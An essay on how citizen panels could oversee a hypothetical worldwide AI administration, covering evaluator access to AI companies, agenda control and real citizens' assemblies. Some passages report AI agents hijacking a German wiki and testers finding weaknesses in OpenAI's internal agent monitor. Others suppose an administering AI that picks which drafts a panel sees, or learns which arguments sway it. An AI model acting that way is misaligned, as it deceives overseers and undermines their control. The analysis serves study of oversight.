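An overall measure of what AI systems are doing can be even harder to check than a single event like the Medicare case. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic noted that it had used its own models for the ratings.

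The figure could still be right. There may be too many work records for people to rate, and ratings that were equally generous in both months would still show a steep rise. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the ratings were generous or consistent, because the company controls the work, the records and the rater. A panel that asked how many of the administration's decisions a human had really reviewed could get an answer that is just as hard to check. Public tests would not settle the matter. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that finding out requires direct evidence from inside AI companies.

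Outsiders can still find weaknesses in the evidence a company gives them. METR (2026) reviewed a section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, METR thought a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. A panel with competent advisers could raise similar objections to the water plan.

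But much of METR's material also came from Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a version of the report with five passages that the public could not see, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer can use this material to judge whether a conclusion follows from the evidence, but cannot always tell whether the company has left out contrary evidence.

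### Auditors inside the building

One remedy is to let outsiders see the evidence before a company selects it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training, speak to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

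By mid-October, six METR employees had office space at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Evaluators with the lowest of three planned levels of access need Anthropic's approval to publish anything.

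Close access can reveal problems a company has missed. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

However, the arrangement is voluntary, and the companies choose their evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to act as an evaluator, although the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody who has other significant business with an AI company should do this work. It would make sense for the panel to choose the administration's auditors, and for the founding rules to guarantee the auditors' budget and right to publish.

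Auditors chosen in this way would no longer depend on the administration's summaries, but would still depend on its records and on imperfect tests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research explains that it is very difficult to know whether evaluators can learn much from test results about behaviour outside the settings they tested. A system that handles river plans well in trials might behave differently during a drought unlike any it was tested on.

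### People who know something the records omit

Auditors also need insiders to tell them where to look. Many scandals in ordinary governments come to light because a clerk or an engineer talks. CNBC describes a dispute that shows why such people need protection. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026, saying they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. METR has proposed that AI developers let evaluators interview staff in private.

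Protected informants could help a panel discover that someone had altered the river data on purpose. They would be less useful for finding mistakes made by the AI systems, because there might be no one who knew about them. An automated administration would also employ far fewer people than an ordinary government, so there would be fewer potential informants and it would be easier to guess who had talked.

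Outsiders sometimes notice a problem first. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI publicly discussed an incident in which its agents had hijacked a German wiki only after Reuters had reported it. Journalists could likewise expose a problem with the river if they could reach people whose wells had turned salty. They would have more trouble exposing a problem with a forecast for 2070, because it has not harmed anyone yet.

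### Other instruments, other models

Raw data would let a panel's advisers check a forecast without relying on the administration's account of it. However, the data would not show them that the administration had put too few gauges on the coast. Somebody else has to do some of the measuring, and the four governments on the river could each run their own gauges. None would be neutral, but the upstream country would want to show that it has little water to spare, while the country at the mouth would want to show that it needs more. Wagner similarly recommends that regulators set powerful interests against one another to help sort through the mass of information. The method fails when all the interests gain from the same error, as they might if every government exaggerated its own need for water.

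The panel could also use AI assistants from rival suppliers. If two assistants each gave misleading advice on yes-or-no questions 30 per cent of the time, for unrelated reasons, both would mislead the panel on the same question only 9 per cent of the time. They would disagree 42 per cent of the time, and the panel would then know to look further. But they could agree and still be wrong if both relied on the same faulty gauges, and they might also share errors because their makers had trained them on similar material.

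Rost assumes a single AI authority when he argues that separate checks fail together. He says that several systems with different goals, each checking the others, would change the analysis, but he leaves open how much they could achieve. Such rivals might not survive on their own under a worldwide administration. The founding rules could require the administration to keep paying for systems it does not control, though it would then be funding checks on itself.

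Human experts called by the panel could check the administration's information about the river only if they had another source. A hydrologist who had measured the river for twenty years before the administration took over could say whether its figures looked plausible. Her successors might have worked only with the administration's data and models, so calling ten of them would not give the panel an independent check. Someone would have to keep paying hydrologists to take their own measurements and run their own model. Even if that model was much worse than the administration's and could not find the best plan, it might show that a forecast was wrong by half.

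Some claims will still be impossible for anyone outside the administration to check. Wagner suggests that courts should defer more to an agency when opposing groups have examined its rule vigorously, and less when only one side could keep up. A panel could apply a similar principle. If the case for the water plan depended on a figure no outsider had been able to test, the panel could send the plan back, or approve it for a few years while someone installed the missing gauges.

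## Who decides what a panel discusses and how the choice is put?

Even with accurate facts about the river, a panel can choose only among the options others give it. Agenda control is the power to decide which questions a panel gets, how they are worded and which options are available. In practice, much of this power belongs to the secretariat, meaning the staff, facilitators and experts who prepare and run a panel's work.

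### Six decisions before the vote

Somebody chooses the panel's topic. If the administration sends the panel its plan for the river but not its plan for the fishing grounds offshore, the panel will never vote on fishing. Somebody also words the question, and "How should the upstream country give up its water?" assumes an answer to "Should it?" Whoever picks the experts can include or leave out an engineer who builds desalination plants. Whoever sets the timetable can schedule her for the first morning or for late on the last afternoon, when few people want to start again. After weeks of discussion, somebody writes up the results and somebody decides which options go on the ballot.

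Choosing the options a panel votes on can be enough to decide the result, even though most of the preparation looks routine and 500 strangers could not do it together on their first day. Suppose all 500 members think the upstream country should give up 12 per cent of its irrigation water, and they like a plan less the further it is from 12. The country now gives up nothing. The administration would prefer 25 per cent, so it offers the panel a yes-or-no vote on 23. Voting no keeps the figure at zero, 12 points from what the members want, while 23 is only 11 points away. All 500 therefore vote yes, although the plan takes nearly twice as much water as any of them wanted.

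*Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?* (Landa and Pevnick, 2020) describes the same weakness in a scheme by Alex Zakaras, in which a chamber drawn by lot could approve or reject an elected legislature's bills but not amend them. The legislature could secure approval by offering a bill the chamber found barely better than the existing law. The paper also discusses John McCormick's proposal for a panel that could veto one law a year. The legislature could weaken that veto by dividing its programme into many small bills, just as the administration could divide the water plan into forty permits.

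The order of votes can also decide the result once there are three options. Suppose the panel can transfer water from upstream, build a desalination plant or change nothing, and its members rank the options like this:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | Transfer | Plant | No change |
| 160 | Plant | No change | Transfer |
| 160 | No change | Transfer | Plant |

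The 180 want to supply the coast as cheaply as possible. The next 160 would help the coast, but not at the farmers' expense. The last 160 doubt that the need is urgent and object most to the cost of the plant. In votes between two options, each option loses to one of the others: the transfer beats the plant by 340 to 160, the plant beats no change by 340 to 160, and no change beats the transfer by 320 to 180.

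Suppose the panel votes in two rounds, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option in the second. The option that the secretariat holds back until the second round then wins, even though every member votes honestly. If the first vote is between the plant and no change, the plant wins and then loses to the transfer. If it is between the transfer and the plant, the transfer wins and then loses to no change. If it is between no change and the transfer, no change wins and then loses to the plant.

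This may not happen often. Umbers (2017), in *The Institutions of Democracy*, calls agenda manipulation "very rare", citing work by Gerry Mackie. Circular majorities require an unusual mix of opinions, and they cannot arise if members disagree only about how much water to transfer and each prefers plans closer to their own figure. An easy remedy is to have members rank all the options at once, so that any circle shows up in the count. The panel would need a rule for breaking the circle, agreed before anyone knew the rankings. One such rule ignores the narrowest of the three majorities, which here would make the transfer win. Ranking does not protect against the 23 per cent offer, however, because that trick works on a panel whose members all agree.

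### Would the staff end up in charge?

Landa and Pevnick share Bagg's worry that whoever trains and briefs people drawn by lot would gain influence over them. They expect members to rely on civil servants and lobbying firms. They also think officials who disliked a decision could delay it until the next group arrived.

Longer terms would reduce this dependence but give interest groups more time to cultivate members, who might hope for a well-paid job afterwards. Landa and Pevnick therefore see a trade-off between capture by officials and capture by special interests. They also see a trade-off between power and safety from capture, since a panel with little power is hardly worth capturing but can't change much. They would use panels mainly to inform elected politicians and the public.

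Umbers (2018) reaches a similar conclusion in *Against Lottocracy*. According to *Umbers* (2019), a summary on the blog Equality by Lot, he argues that inexperienced members would be easy to lobby. He also doubts that the good behaviour of citizens' juries is much guide to how powerful bodies would behave, because outsiders have more reason to interfere with a body that makes laws. Bagg cites Umbers when warning about attempts to win over facilitators. A lobbyist who cannot reach 500 members before they go home might concentrate on a dozen permanent staff instead.

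These are arguments about incentives, and Landa and Pevnick acknowledge that no government by lot exists to test them on. *Citizens' chambers* (2018), an article on the Australian blog Club Troppo, offers a little evidence on the other side. It claims that newcomers elected for tiny parties resisted inducements and threats better than career politicians did, because they had less of a political career to protect. But those newcomers had chosen to stand for office, and their resistance to bribes doesn't show that they would notice an unfairly worded question.

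American state legislatures provide a partial test. In the early 1990s, 21 states adopted limits on how long legislators could serve, which removed experienced members but left the officials around them in place. *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Carey, Niemi and colleagues, 2006), which surveyed legislators in all 50 states, found that term limits weakened party leaders and committee chairs and gave governors and government agencies more influence over legislation. *Institutional Change in American Politics* (2007), a collection edited by Kurtz, Cain and Niemi, describes gains for the legislatures' own staff in some states but no uniform shift.

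Legislators' impressions do not measure who got their way. Even term-limited legislators serve for years and have parties to advise them, so panel members who served for weeks would probably depend on others more. The finding about the executive matters most for the river, where the executive is the administration that the panel is supposed to check.

If the administration's systems are trying to do their job, they might not delay decisions as a resentful official would. But a secretariat can steer a panel without bad motives. Someone who is sure that the water plan is right may sincerely think the desalination plant would waste the panel's time and leave it off the programme.

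### Who set the agenda in France?

The French government set the topic, target and deadline for the Citizens' Convention for Climate before its members met, and asked them to propose the measures. President Emmanuel Macron launched the convention in 2019 after the *gilets jaunes* protests against policies that many people considered unfair. A letter from his prime minister asked 150 people drawn by lot to find ways of cutting France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent between 1990 and 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". The members held seven three-day sessions between October 2019 and June 2020 and produced 149 proposals (Giraudet, 2023).

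About thirty social scientists observed the sessions and promised not to interfere. In *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy*, Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022) asked whether the organisers had left the members in charge of the result. They found that the committee running the convention strongly influenced how members framed the problem. The members then selected ideas, and legal and technical advisers helped them turn these into detailed proposals.

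Giraudet and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the members kept their freedom of choice. The members took a carbon tax, an obvious subject for a climate assembly, off the agenda and declined to submit their proposals to a referendum. This is good evidence that a panel can refuse what its organisers put in front of it, but weaker evidence that the members considered every option they might have wanted, because an observer can't easily notice an option that nobody mentions. The surveys don't settle whether they did, since at most 65 of the 150 members answered the questions in the final session.

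The convention also had less power than the panels that worry Landa and Pevnick, and Umbers. It could only make recommendations, and the government that had written its mandate also decided what to do with them. Macron had promised that the proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to voters or directly into regulations. In June 2020 he rejected three of them and accepted the other 146. Some later became part of a climate law, after ministers and members of parliament had changed them.

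Published counts of how many proposals France adopted vary widely. The figure of 146 out of 149, or 98 per cent, counts every proposal Macron agreed to take forward. In March 2021, the environmental news site Reporterre put the share at about 10 per cent, counting only proposals that had survived unchanged. Both figures can be right, because the government had accepted most of the other proposals in principle and then weakened, postponed or dropped them.

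The convention wanted to end domestic flights on routes where a train took less than four hours. The law set the limit at two and a half hours, which spared many of those routes. People could count the proposal as adopted, as weakened, or as rejected on the routes between the two limits. The date of the count also matters, since a measure may appear in a bill but not in the final law, or wait years for the regulations that bring it into force. A simple count gives a minor change to a label the same weight as a change to the whole transport system.

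The members' own assessment was closer to the lower figure. In February 2021 they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for its use of their work. Internazionale reports that many felt shut out when lobbyists and politicians made significant changes to their proposals, although 73 per cent still thought that citizens' assemblies could improve democratic life. A river panel could avoid some of this argument by stating what would count as carrying out its decision. For example, "Build a plant that supplies every coastal town by 2035" is harder to weaken than "invest in desalination".

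### Two Belgian ways of choosing the topic

In France, the government decided to hold an assembly and chose what it would discuss. Since 2019, Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, has had a standing council of 24 citizens that chooses the topics. Its members serve for eighteen months and normally come from earlier assemblies. A separate assembly of 25 to 50 people drawn by lot discusses each topic and makes recommendations, and the council then tracks what the regional parliament does with them.

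The people who pick the topic do not write the recommendations, so it is harder for them to choose a topic to get a particular answer. Council members have also served in an assembly, so they may recognise a loaded question or an impossible timetable. But the council can suggest only topics within the powers of a small regional parliament, and that parliament's administration supplies the permanent secretary who supports the work.

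Brussels lets the public propose topics and includes politicians in the discussion. Its parliament convenes committees of 45 randomly selected citizens and 15 members of parliament. A petition with at least 1,000 signatures can require parliament to decide whether to convene one. A petition about the city's rubbish gathered 1,143 signatures in 2025, and the organisers invited 10,000 residents the following spring. They drew 45 people from the 760 who replied, adjusting for characteristics such as age, gender and education.

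Internazionale's reporter watched the third of the committee's five meetings. The members of parliament began by presenting their parties' positions on rubbish collection and fines. The committee then split into groups, with two or three politicians in each. People wrote ideas on sticky notes, and a facilitator put similar ones together and copied them onto a flip chart. In the afternoon, each group sent one politician and one citizen to present its list, and an expert commented on the proposals, often criticising them heavily.

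The politicians who take part may later defend the recommendations in parliament, which could keep those recommendations from ending up like the French proposals. But the politicians also help write recommendations they will later vote on. The reporter saw no sign that the citizens were intimidated, and everyone used first names, but a politician who knows the budget can be more persuasive when friendly than when rude.

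Applying the Brussels arrangement to the river would give the administration a seat in every small group. This would make the proposals more practical, but a system that may argue better than any human debater would be in the room while members were still forming their opinions. A jury reviewing the plan could also no longer treat it as the administration's own work.

### An AI system that writes the group's opinion

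A facilitator who groups two sticky notes together is doing some drafting, because they are deciding that the notes mean roughly the same thing. The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, automates this drafting. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. One language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings, much as an election combines ballots, and shows the group the winning statement. Members write criticisms of it, which the system uses to produce a revised statement.

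In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator that writes statements of a group's common ground on more than 5,000 people in Britain. Participants preferred its statements to those of a human mediator 56 per cent of the time. They also rated its statements as clearer, more informative and less biased, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The successful statements reflected the majority's view while making room for dissenters' criticisms. Results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly of about 200 people chosen to resemble the British population.

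A lead of 56 to 44 is modest, and the human mediators were other participants rather than professionals. Still, a system that can produce acceptable statements for many small groups at once would be very useful to a panel of 500 people who speak dozens of languages.

The experiments tested a system designed to find the statement the group would like best, so they don't show what happens when the drafter has a stake in the answer. Suppose the administration drafts the river panel's conclusions and produces fifty candidate statements, a dozen of which would satisfy most members. Under one, the upstream country should give up water "where necessary"; under another, it should do so "only if no affordable alternative exists". The administration shows the panel only the first. The members see their concerns clearly expressed in it and approve it without learning that they would have preferred the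 second.

This resembles the 23 per cent offer, except that the drafter no longer has to guess how far it can go. It could use the predictions that help the Habermas Machine find the most popular statement to find the least popular one that would still pass. The bias could also be accidental. A system that had learned about the river from the administration's documents might treat the plan's vocabulary as neutral and call the transfer "rebalancing" because every document uses that word.

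Panel members could protect themselves by having at least two independent systems draft the text and by seeing the drafts each system rejected. Letting any group of, say, twenty members put its own wording to the vote would help even more. None of these safeguards requires members to understand how a drafting system works.

### Dividing the agenda among several bodies

In a 2013 article, Terry Bouricius, a former Vermont legislator, proposed going further than Ostbelgien by splitting law-making among several bodies. An agenda council of up to 400 people drawn by lot would choose topics with the help of professional staff. Groups of volunteers would draft proposals, and review panels drawn by lot would hear experts and turn the drafts into a bill. A separate jury would then hear the arguments for and against and vote by secret ballot. Other bodies would set the procedures and supervise the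 staff.

The final jury would still get a yes-or-no question, but another sample of the same population would have framed it. That sample would have little reason to propose 23 per cent when nearly everyone wants 12, which is the design's main advantage over having the administration write the options. Its weakness is that many bodies handle the proposal. If one secretariat served them all, only its staff would see the whole process, and dividing the members' work might leave the staff with more influence than before.

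It may be simpler to let other people add options. In *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy*, large juries choose topics and bills from lists supplied by elected legislators. One commenter objects that the legislators could keep popular ideas off the list. The author replies that an idea would need only one legislator to propose it. In the river case, any of the four governments could put a rival plan on the ballot. If the upstream country proposed 12 per cent, the administration's plan for 23 per cent would lose by 500 votes to none.

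Letting a panel choose from a list of plans only works while the list is short. Umbers cites evidence that voters choose less competently as the number of options grows. An interested party could also hide a good plan among thirty bad ones. A preliminary vote could reduce the list to four or five, provided that the panel's members, not the staff, decided which plans to cut.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects in *Debating Sortition*, a discussion by Hennig, Lafont and colleagues (2023), that when a few randomly chosen people decide for everyone, the rest have no formal means of shaping the agenda. Petitions would give them one, but it is hard to set a threshold that works worldwide. Brussels requires 1,000 signatures from about 1.25 million inhabitants, or roughly one person in 1,250. The same share of the world's population would be more than six million people, far more than live in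 a few coastal towns with salty wells. A low worldwide threshold would let any well-funded group fill the panels' calendar. It would make more sense to count signatures only among those a decision affects, such as the inhabitants of the river basin, though somebody would have to draw the boundary.

Panels could also hire their own staff. Under the same jury-based proposal, juries would appoint the moderators and perhaps vote on removing them. A commenter doubts that moderators could be trusted to be neutral if the jury had the final say over laws. The author concedes the danger but thinks these checks would contain it. Members who serve for a few weeks could not recruit staff before they started, so each outgoing panel would have to appoint staff for a later one. The outgoing panel would at least know from experience which facilitators had cut people off and which summaries had left things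 out.

Short contracts would stop the staff from outlasting every panel they served, but would also lose some of the experience that makes them useful. The systems the staff use are a harder problem. If a secretariat chosen by the panel still used the administration's systems to translate the hearings, sort the members' comments and draft the options, the administration would continue to write the panel's agenda.

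## How far does the record of real citizen panels reach?

Most panels that governments have drawn by lot in recent years advised a town or region on one subject and then disbanded. *Innovative public participation*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), counts 733 panels in 34 countries between 1979 and 2023. Of these, 96 per cent were in OECD member countries, which are mostly rich democracies. According to the OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation*, more than 80,000 people took part in the member countries, a little over 110 per panel. Of the 148 panels recorded there from 2021 to 2023, 103 were local or regional.

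These panels recommend policies to a public authority, which decides what to do with them. The authority accepted at least half of the recommendations in about two-thirds of cases, according to *What are the hard conversations happening around the world?*, a facilitation firm's summary of OECD data. Accepting a proposal is much easier than carrying it out, as the French climate convention found. Few panels are permanent. By 2023 the OECD knew of 41 whose rules required them to recur, up from 22 in 2020.

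The OECD's count is probably too low. A German report summarised in *2025 review* (2026) puts the total for Germany alone at over 400, including 58 that started or finished in 2025. But more complete records might not make the evidence less Western. Česnulaitytė lists 289 cases in an earlier version of the OECD's count, which stopped in 2019. Only seven were in countries outside the OECD (Argentina, Brazil, China and Mongolia), and all seven were Deliberative Polls, in which people answer the same survey before and after discussing a subject.

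### Two assemblies for the whole world

The first citizens' assembly to draw its members from the whole world met online from October to December 2021. An algorithm picked 100 points on the map, and community organisations within 200 kilometres of each point found four to six candidates. A final draw chose one candidate per point, so that the group would match the world's population in age, gender, education and attitude to climate change. Ninety-nine people took part and 98 stayed to the end. They spent 68 hours on how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis "in a fair and effective way", and wrote a declaration for COP26, that year's UN climate summit.

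Global Assembly (2022), the organisers' account, shows that the 99 members needed a lot of help. Each had a local host, who arranged translation, payment and often an internet connection. Another 56 people facilitated sessions, took notes or edited the results, and nine regional organisations managed the hosts. The project raised US$972,535, mostly from charitable foundations, against a target of $1.2 million. The amount raised was about $9,800 per member, although some of it went to other activities.

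In *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) evaluated the assembly using surveys, observation and 48 interviews. They found it better at teaching than at deliberation. Members described it as a classroom, with facilitators as teachers and other members as classmates. Experts recorded their testimony in advance, so members had little chance to question them. English was the common language, and translation quality varied so much that some members may not have been able to express their views fully.

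The members' views were also less varied than their backgrounds. Hardly anyone questioned economic growth or doubted that climate change was real, and Curato and colleagues think the choice of experts may partly explain this. This suggests that the river panel's 500 members, though they come from 100 countries, could still discuss the plan in the terms the briefing gave them.

Some obstacles came from members' circumstances more than from the design of the sessions. Most discussions took place in the late afternoon or evening, which suits someone with an office job. One woman in South America rode twelve kilometres by motorbike to reach her translator, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. A member in a conflict zone in central Africa asked the translator to come to their home, because going out would have broken a curfew. People who worked informally could lose future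 work by missing a day, which a stipend doesn't make up for.

Curato and colleagues chose to interview mainly disadvantaged members, so their findings do not describe the average experience. In the organisers' closing poll, 97 per cent of members said taking part had been valuable to them. The evaluators acknowledge that they were not complete outsiders. Curato chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, which makes the report's criticisms more convincing than its praise.

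The assembly had little effect on COP26. No public authority had commissioned it, so nobody had agreed beforehand to consider the result. The UN secretary-general endorsed it, and it got speaking slots at five events in the area reserved for accredited participants. But two of the organisers later wrote that it was "fair to assume that the impact was limited".

Its successor had government backing. According to Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*, it supported Brazil's presidency of the COP30 climate summit. From January to March 2026, 105 people from about 60 countries discussed how to feed everyone while tackling climate change, and agreed on 22 "calls to action". Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective* reports that they met for 14 three-hour sessions. This was 26 hours less than the 2021 assembly had, although its organisers had wanted more time for deliberation.

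The Brazilian presidency promised to present the findings of its wider programme of citizen participation at the UN's mid-year climate conference in Bonn, according to Iswe Foundation's *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* (2025). The press release calls this a "direct, formal role" in shaping policy, but presenting findings does not oblige anyone to act on them. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the next summit, that November, ended without an overarching agreement because governments could not settle a dispute over fossil fuels. Blaming 105 people for that would be unfair, but the failure does show the limits of advising a body that can act only by consensus.

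### Panels for the European Commission and for Meta

Unlike the Global Assembly's organisers, the European Commission can use a panel's recommendations in the laws it proposes. In 2021 and 2022, the EU's Conference on the Future of Europe brought together four panels of 200 randomly selected people. The Commission has since convened panels of about 150 on subjects such as food waste, virtual worlds and energy efficiency. A panel typically meets for three weekends, with professional interpretation available in the EU's 24 official languages, so members don't have to depend on local volunteers.

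It is harder to tell what these panels changed. The one on food waste made 23 recommendations in early 2023, and that summer the Commission proposed binding targets for reducing waste. But it had promised to do so in 2020, before the panel existed. The Commission also chose the panel's subject, so the panel is weak evidence that citizens can get an authority to do something it had not already planned.

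Meta, the owner of Facebook, has run much larger panels with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In December 2022, more than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying and harassment in virtual reality. In October 2023, about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave. Most thought a chatbot could use past conversations as long as users knew about it. In both forums, which were Deliberative Polls, participants talked in small video groups. Software, rather than a human facilitator, managed the queue of speakers and encouraged quiet people to contribute.

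Meta's forums are the best evidence that a panel of 500 people speaking many languages is practical. They also asked ordinary people about AI, though the questions concerned general principles for a product people could try for themselves. Nobody asked the participants to check whether a particular system had followed those principles, and Meta kept the power to decide what to do with the answers.

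### A citizens' track in the UN's talks on AI

Some of the people behind the Global Assembly now want a similar arrangement for AI. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with over 2,000 participants, according to *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* (Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier, 2026). On the opening day, a group of campaigners and researchers published a white paper calling for a "citizens' track". Local groups would hold community assemblies on AI, and a transnational panel would deliberate alongside them. UN bodies would create "docking points", which *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies) describes as spaces to hear, consider and engage with the results.

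A case book published with the white paper collects over 80 exercises in public participation on AI from the past five years. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) reports that they involved more than 200,000 people from over 95 countries. This is far more than the OECD's total for four decades, but the book covers many kinds of participation, so we can infer little from the figure about how many people were chosen by lot.

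At the end of July, one of the campaign's organisers wrote in a blog post for Connected by Data (2026), a campaign group, that the next steps had no dedicated budget. He hoped that hundreds of community assemblies would feed into the next dialogue, scheduled for May 2027 in New York (United Nations, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). In September the campaign was still designing a toolkit for these assemblies, according to Citizens' Track on AI.

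Most of the planned growth would come from community assemblies, which may not use a lottery. In 2021, about 1,300 people in at least 41 countries joined such assemblies alongside the Global Assembly, and anyone could organise one. Letting anyone organise an assembly is a good way to involve more people, but it gives up the protection against capture that a lottery offers, since a company with a stake in AI rules could organise fifty of its own.

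DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, raised a more basic objection before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. It argued that a global assembly on AI sounds like a great idea, but that no public authority "with teeth" exists at that level to carry out its decisions. It preferred local, regional and EU assemblies. A worldwide administration would supply the missing authority, but its existence alone would not give the assembly any control over it.

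### Nineteen people inspecting a county

California's civil grand juries are the panels most like an oversight body. They are much older than the others and attract little attention outside the state. Each of California's 58 counties has one, usually of 19 people, that spends a year investigating how the county and its local agencies work. The jurors choose most of their subjects. They can examine public records, visit jails, call witnesses and, with a court's approval, hire experts. They then publish their findings and recommendations.

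State law requires the officials concerned to respond, within 60 days for an elected county officer and 90 for a governing board. They must say whether they agree with each finding. They must also say whether they have carried out each recommendation, will do so by a stated date, need up to six months to study it, or reject it, and they must explain any rejection. A California county therefore can't turn down a recommendation without saying so, as a government can when it only has to "take note" of a panel's advice.

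Officials must answer a jury's recommendations but don't have to carry them out. There appears to be no statewide count of how many they carry out, and a count based on their answers would be unreliable because an official can promise a change and then forget about it. A later jury can check whether officials kept their promises, but it also has its own year's work to do. Up to ten jurors may stay for a second year, which preserves some memory of what officials promised.

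The consequences can go further in one situation, when a grand jury formally accuses a local official of wilful or corrupt misconduct. An ordinary trial jury then decides whether the official loses the post. The civil grand jury of Santa Clara County accused the county's sheriff in 2021, and she resigned in the autumn of 2022, days before the trial jury found her guilty. Citizens can therefore force out a powerful official who fights the charge, at least when prosecutors and courts support them.

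In many counties, grand jurors are chosen only partly by chance. People apply, judges interview them, and the final draw is from the candidates the judges have approved. The work takes many hours a week for little pay, so retired people tend to be heavily overrepresented. Their record is therefore better evidence of what committed amateurs can find out than of what a cross-section of the public would decide.

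A body like this for the river could sit for a year, choose which of the administration's activities to examine, and visit the coastal wells. It would avoid several problems that arise when a secretariat sets the agenda, but it would still need legal and technical advice. California's grand juries often get their legal advice from the county's lawyers, who also advise the departments under investigation.

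### Lay people advising a health agency

Grand juries mostly examine conduct, whereas the Citizens Council of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) dealt with value judgments. NICE advises on which treatments the health service in England should offer, and its analysts estimate how much health a treatment produces for its cost. These estimates cannot settle whether a year of life should count for more in a young person than in an old one, so from 2002 NICE put such questions to the council's 30 lay members. They met for a few days at a time and heard from experts with different views. Members served for up to three years, with some leaving each year.

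NICE invited applications for the council and selected people who together would roughly resemble the population, excluding anyone who worked for the health service or its suppliers. The council thus had the mix of people that advocates of representative panels want, but its members were not chosen by lottery, which is meant to protect the selection from interference.

NICE followed some of the council's advice. The council thought that health should not count for more at one age than at another, though age could matter where it affected how well a treatment worked, and NICE took much the same position in its guidelines on social value judgments. The council also considered the "rule of rescue", the impulse to save an identifiable person in immediate danger whatever the cost. Most members wanted NICE to make some allowance for it, but NICE declined, reasoning that spending money on a rescue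 would leave less for other patients.

The water plan would need much the same division of labour between analysts and a panel. But NICE's answer on the rule of rescue shows that an agency with a consistent theory of value can treat a panel's disagreement as a mistake. NICE may have been right, but the council had no power to insist on its view. NICE eventually replaced the council with exercises that recruit new participants for each subject.

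### What nobody has tried

In these cases, lay people have deliberated across dozens of countries, investigated officials, and made value judgments for experts. But no panel drawn from the whole world has had the power to stop a decision. *Deliberation in legal texts* (Smith, Redman and Thorburn, 2026) collects laws that establish deliberative bodies, along with the clauses that make them binding. Such a clause may require a government to convene a panel, or to answer it, without requiring the government to obey it.

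As Umbers warns, the good record of advisory panels may be a poor guide to how powerful ones would behave. A river panel able to block a plan worth billions would attract kinds of pressure that the Global Assembly never faced. Trial juries do face such pressure, and their experience suggests that panels can often cope with it when the state protects them. But in a river dispute, the state protecting the panel might also be a party to the case.

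None of these bodies has overseen anything more capable than a human organisation. The experiments with AI debate test parts of such oversight, but the participants are strangers who work for about an hour with made-up stakes.

California's grand juries have inspected counties for well over a century, so lay oversight can last. But the officials they inspect retire and forget, whereas an automated administration would remember every panel it had faced and could learn which arguments worked on which kinds of people. Each new panel would start almost from nothing. After ten years, the administration might be much better at winning a panel's approval, even if it had never set out to manipulate anyone. Nobody has run worldwide panels for long enough to see whether this happens, since the Global Assembly lasted twelve weeks and its successor eight.

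### A thousand panels a year

Suppose panels of 150 people decided 1,000 of the administration's most important cases each year. They would need 150,000 members a year, nearly twice as many as the OECD counted in its member countries in over forty years. Over fifty years, 7.5 million people would serve. If the world has 6 billion adults, a person's chance of serving would be

(1,000 × 150 × 50) ÷ 6,000,000,000 ≈ 0.13%

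or about one in 800. The supply of people would therefore not be a problem.

Staff would be harder to find. The Global Assembly used about 165 hosts, facilitators, notetakers and regional organisations for 99 members, the equivalent of 250 for a panel of 150. If each panel lasted twelve weeks, around 230 panels would be in session at any time, supported by nearly 60,000 people. At the Global Assembly's cost per member, the system would cost about $1.5 billion a year. These rough figures come from a first attempt that relied on enthusiasm, so the real costs would probably be higher, but a world government could afford several times as much. Automated moderators, which Meta's forums used, could reduce the number of staff needed, provided the administration did not supply them.

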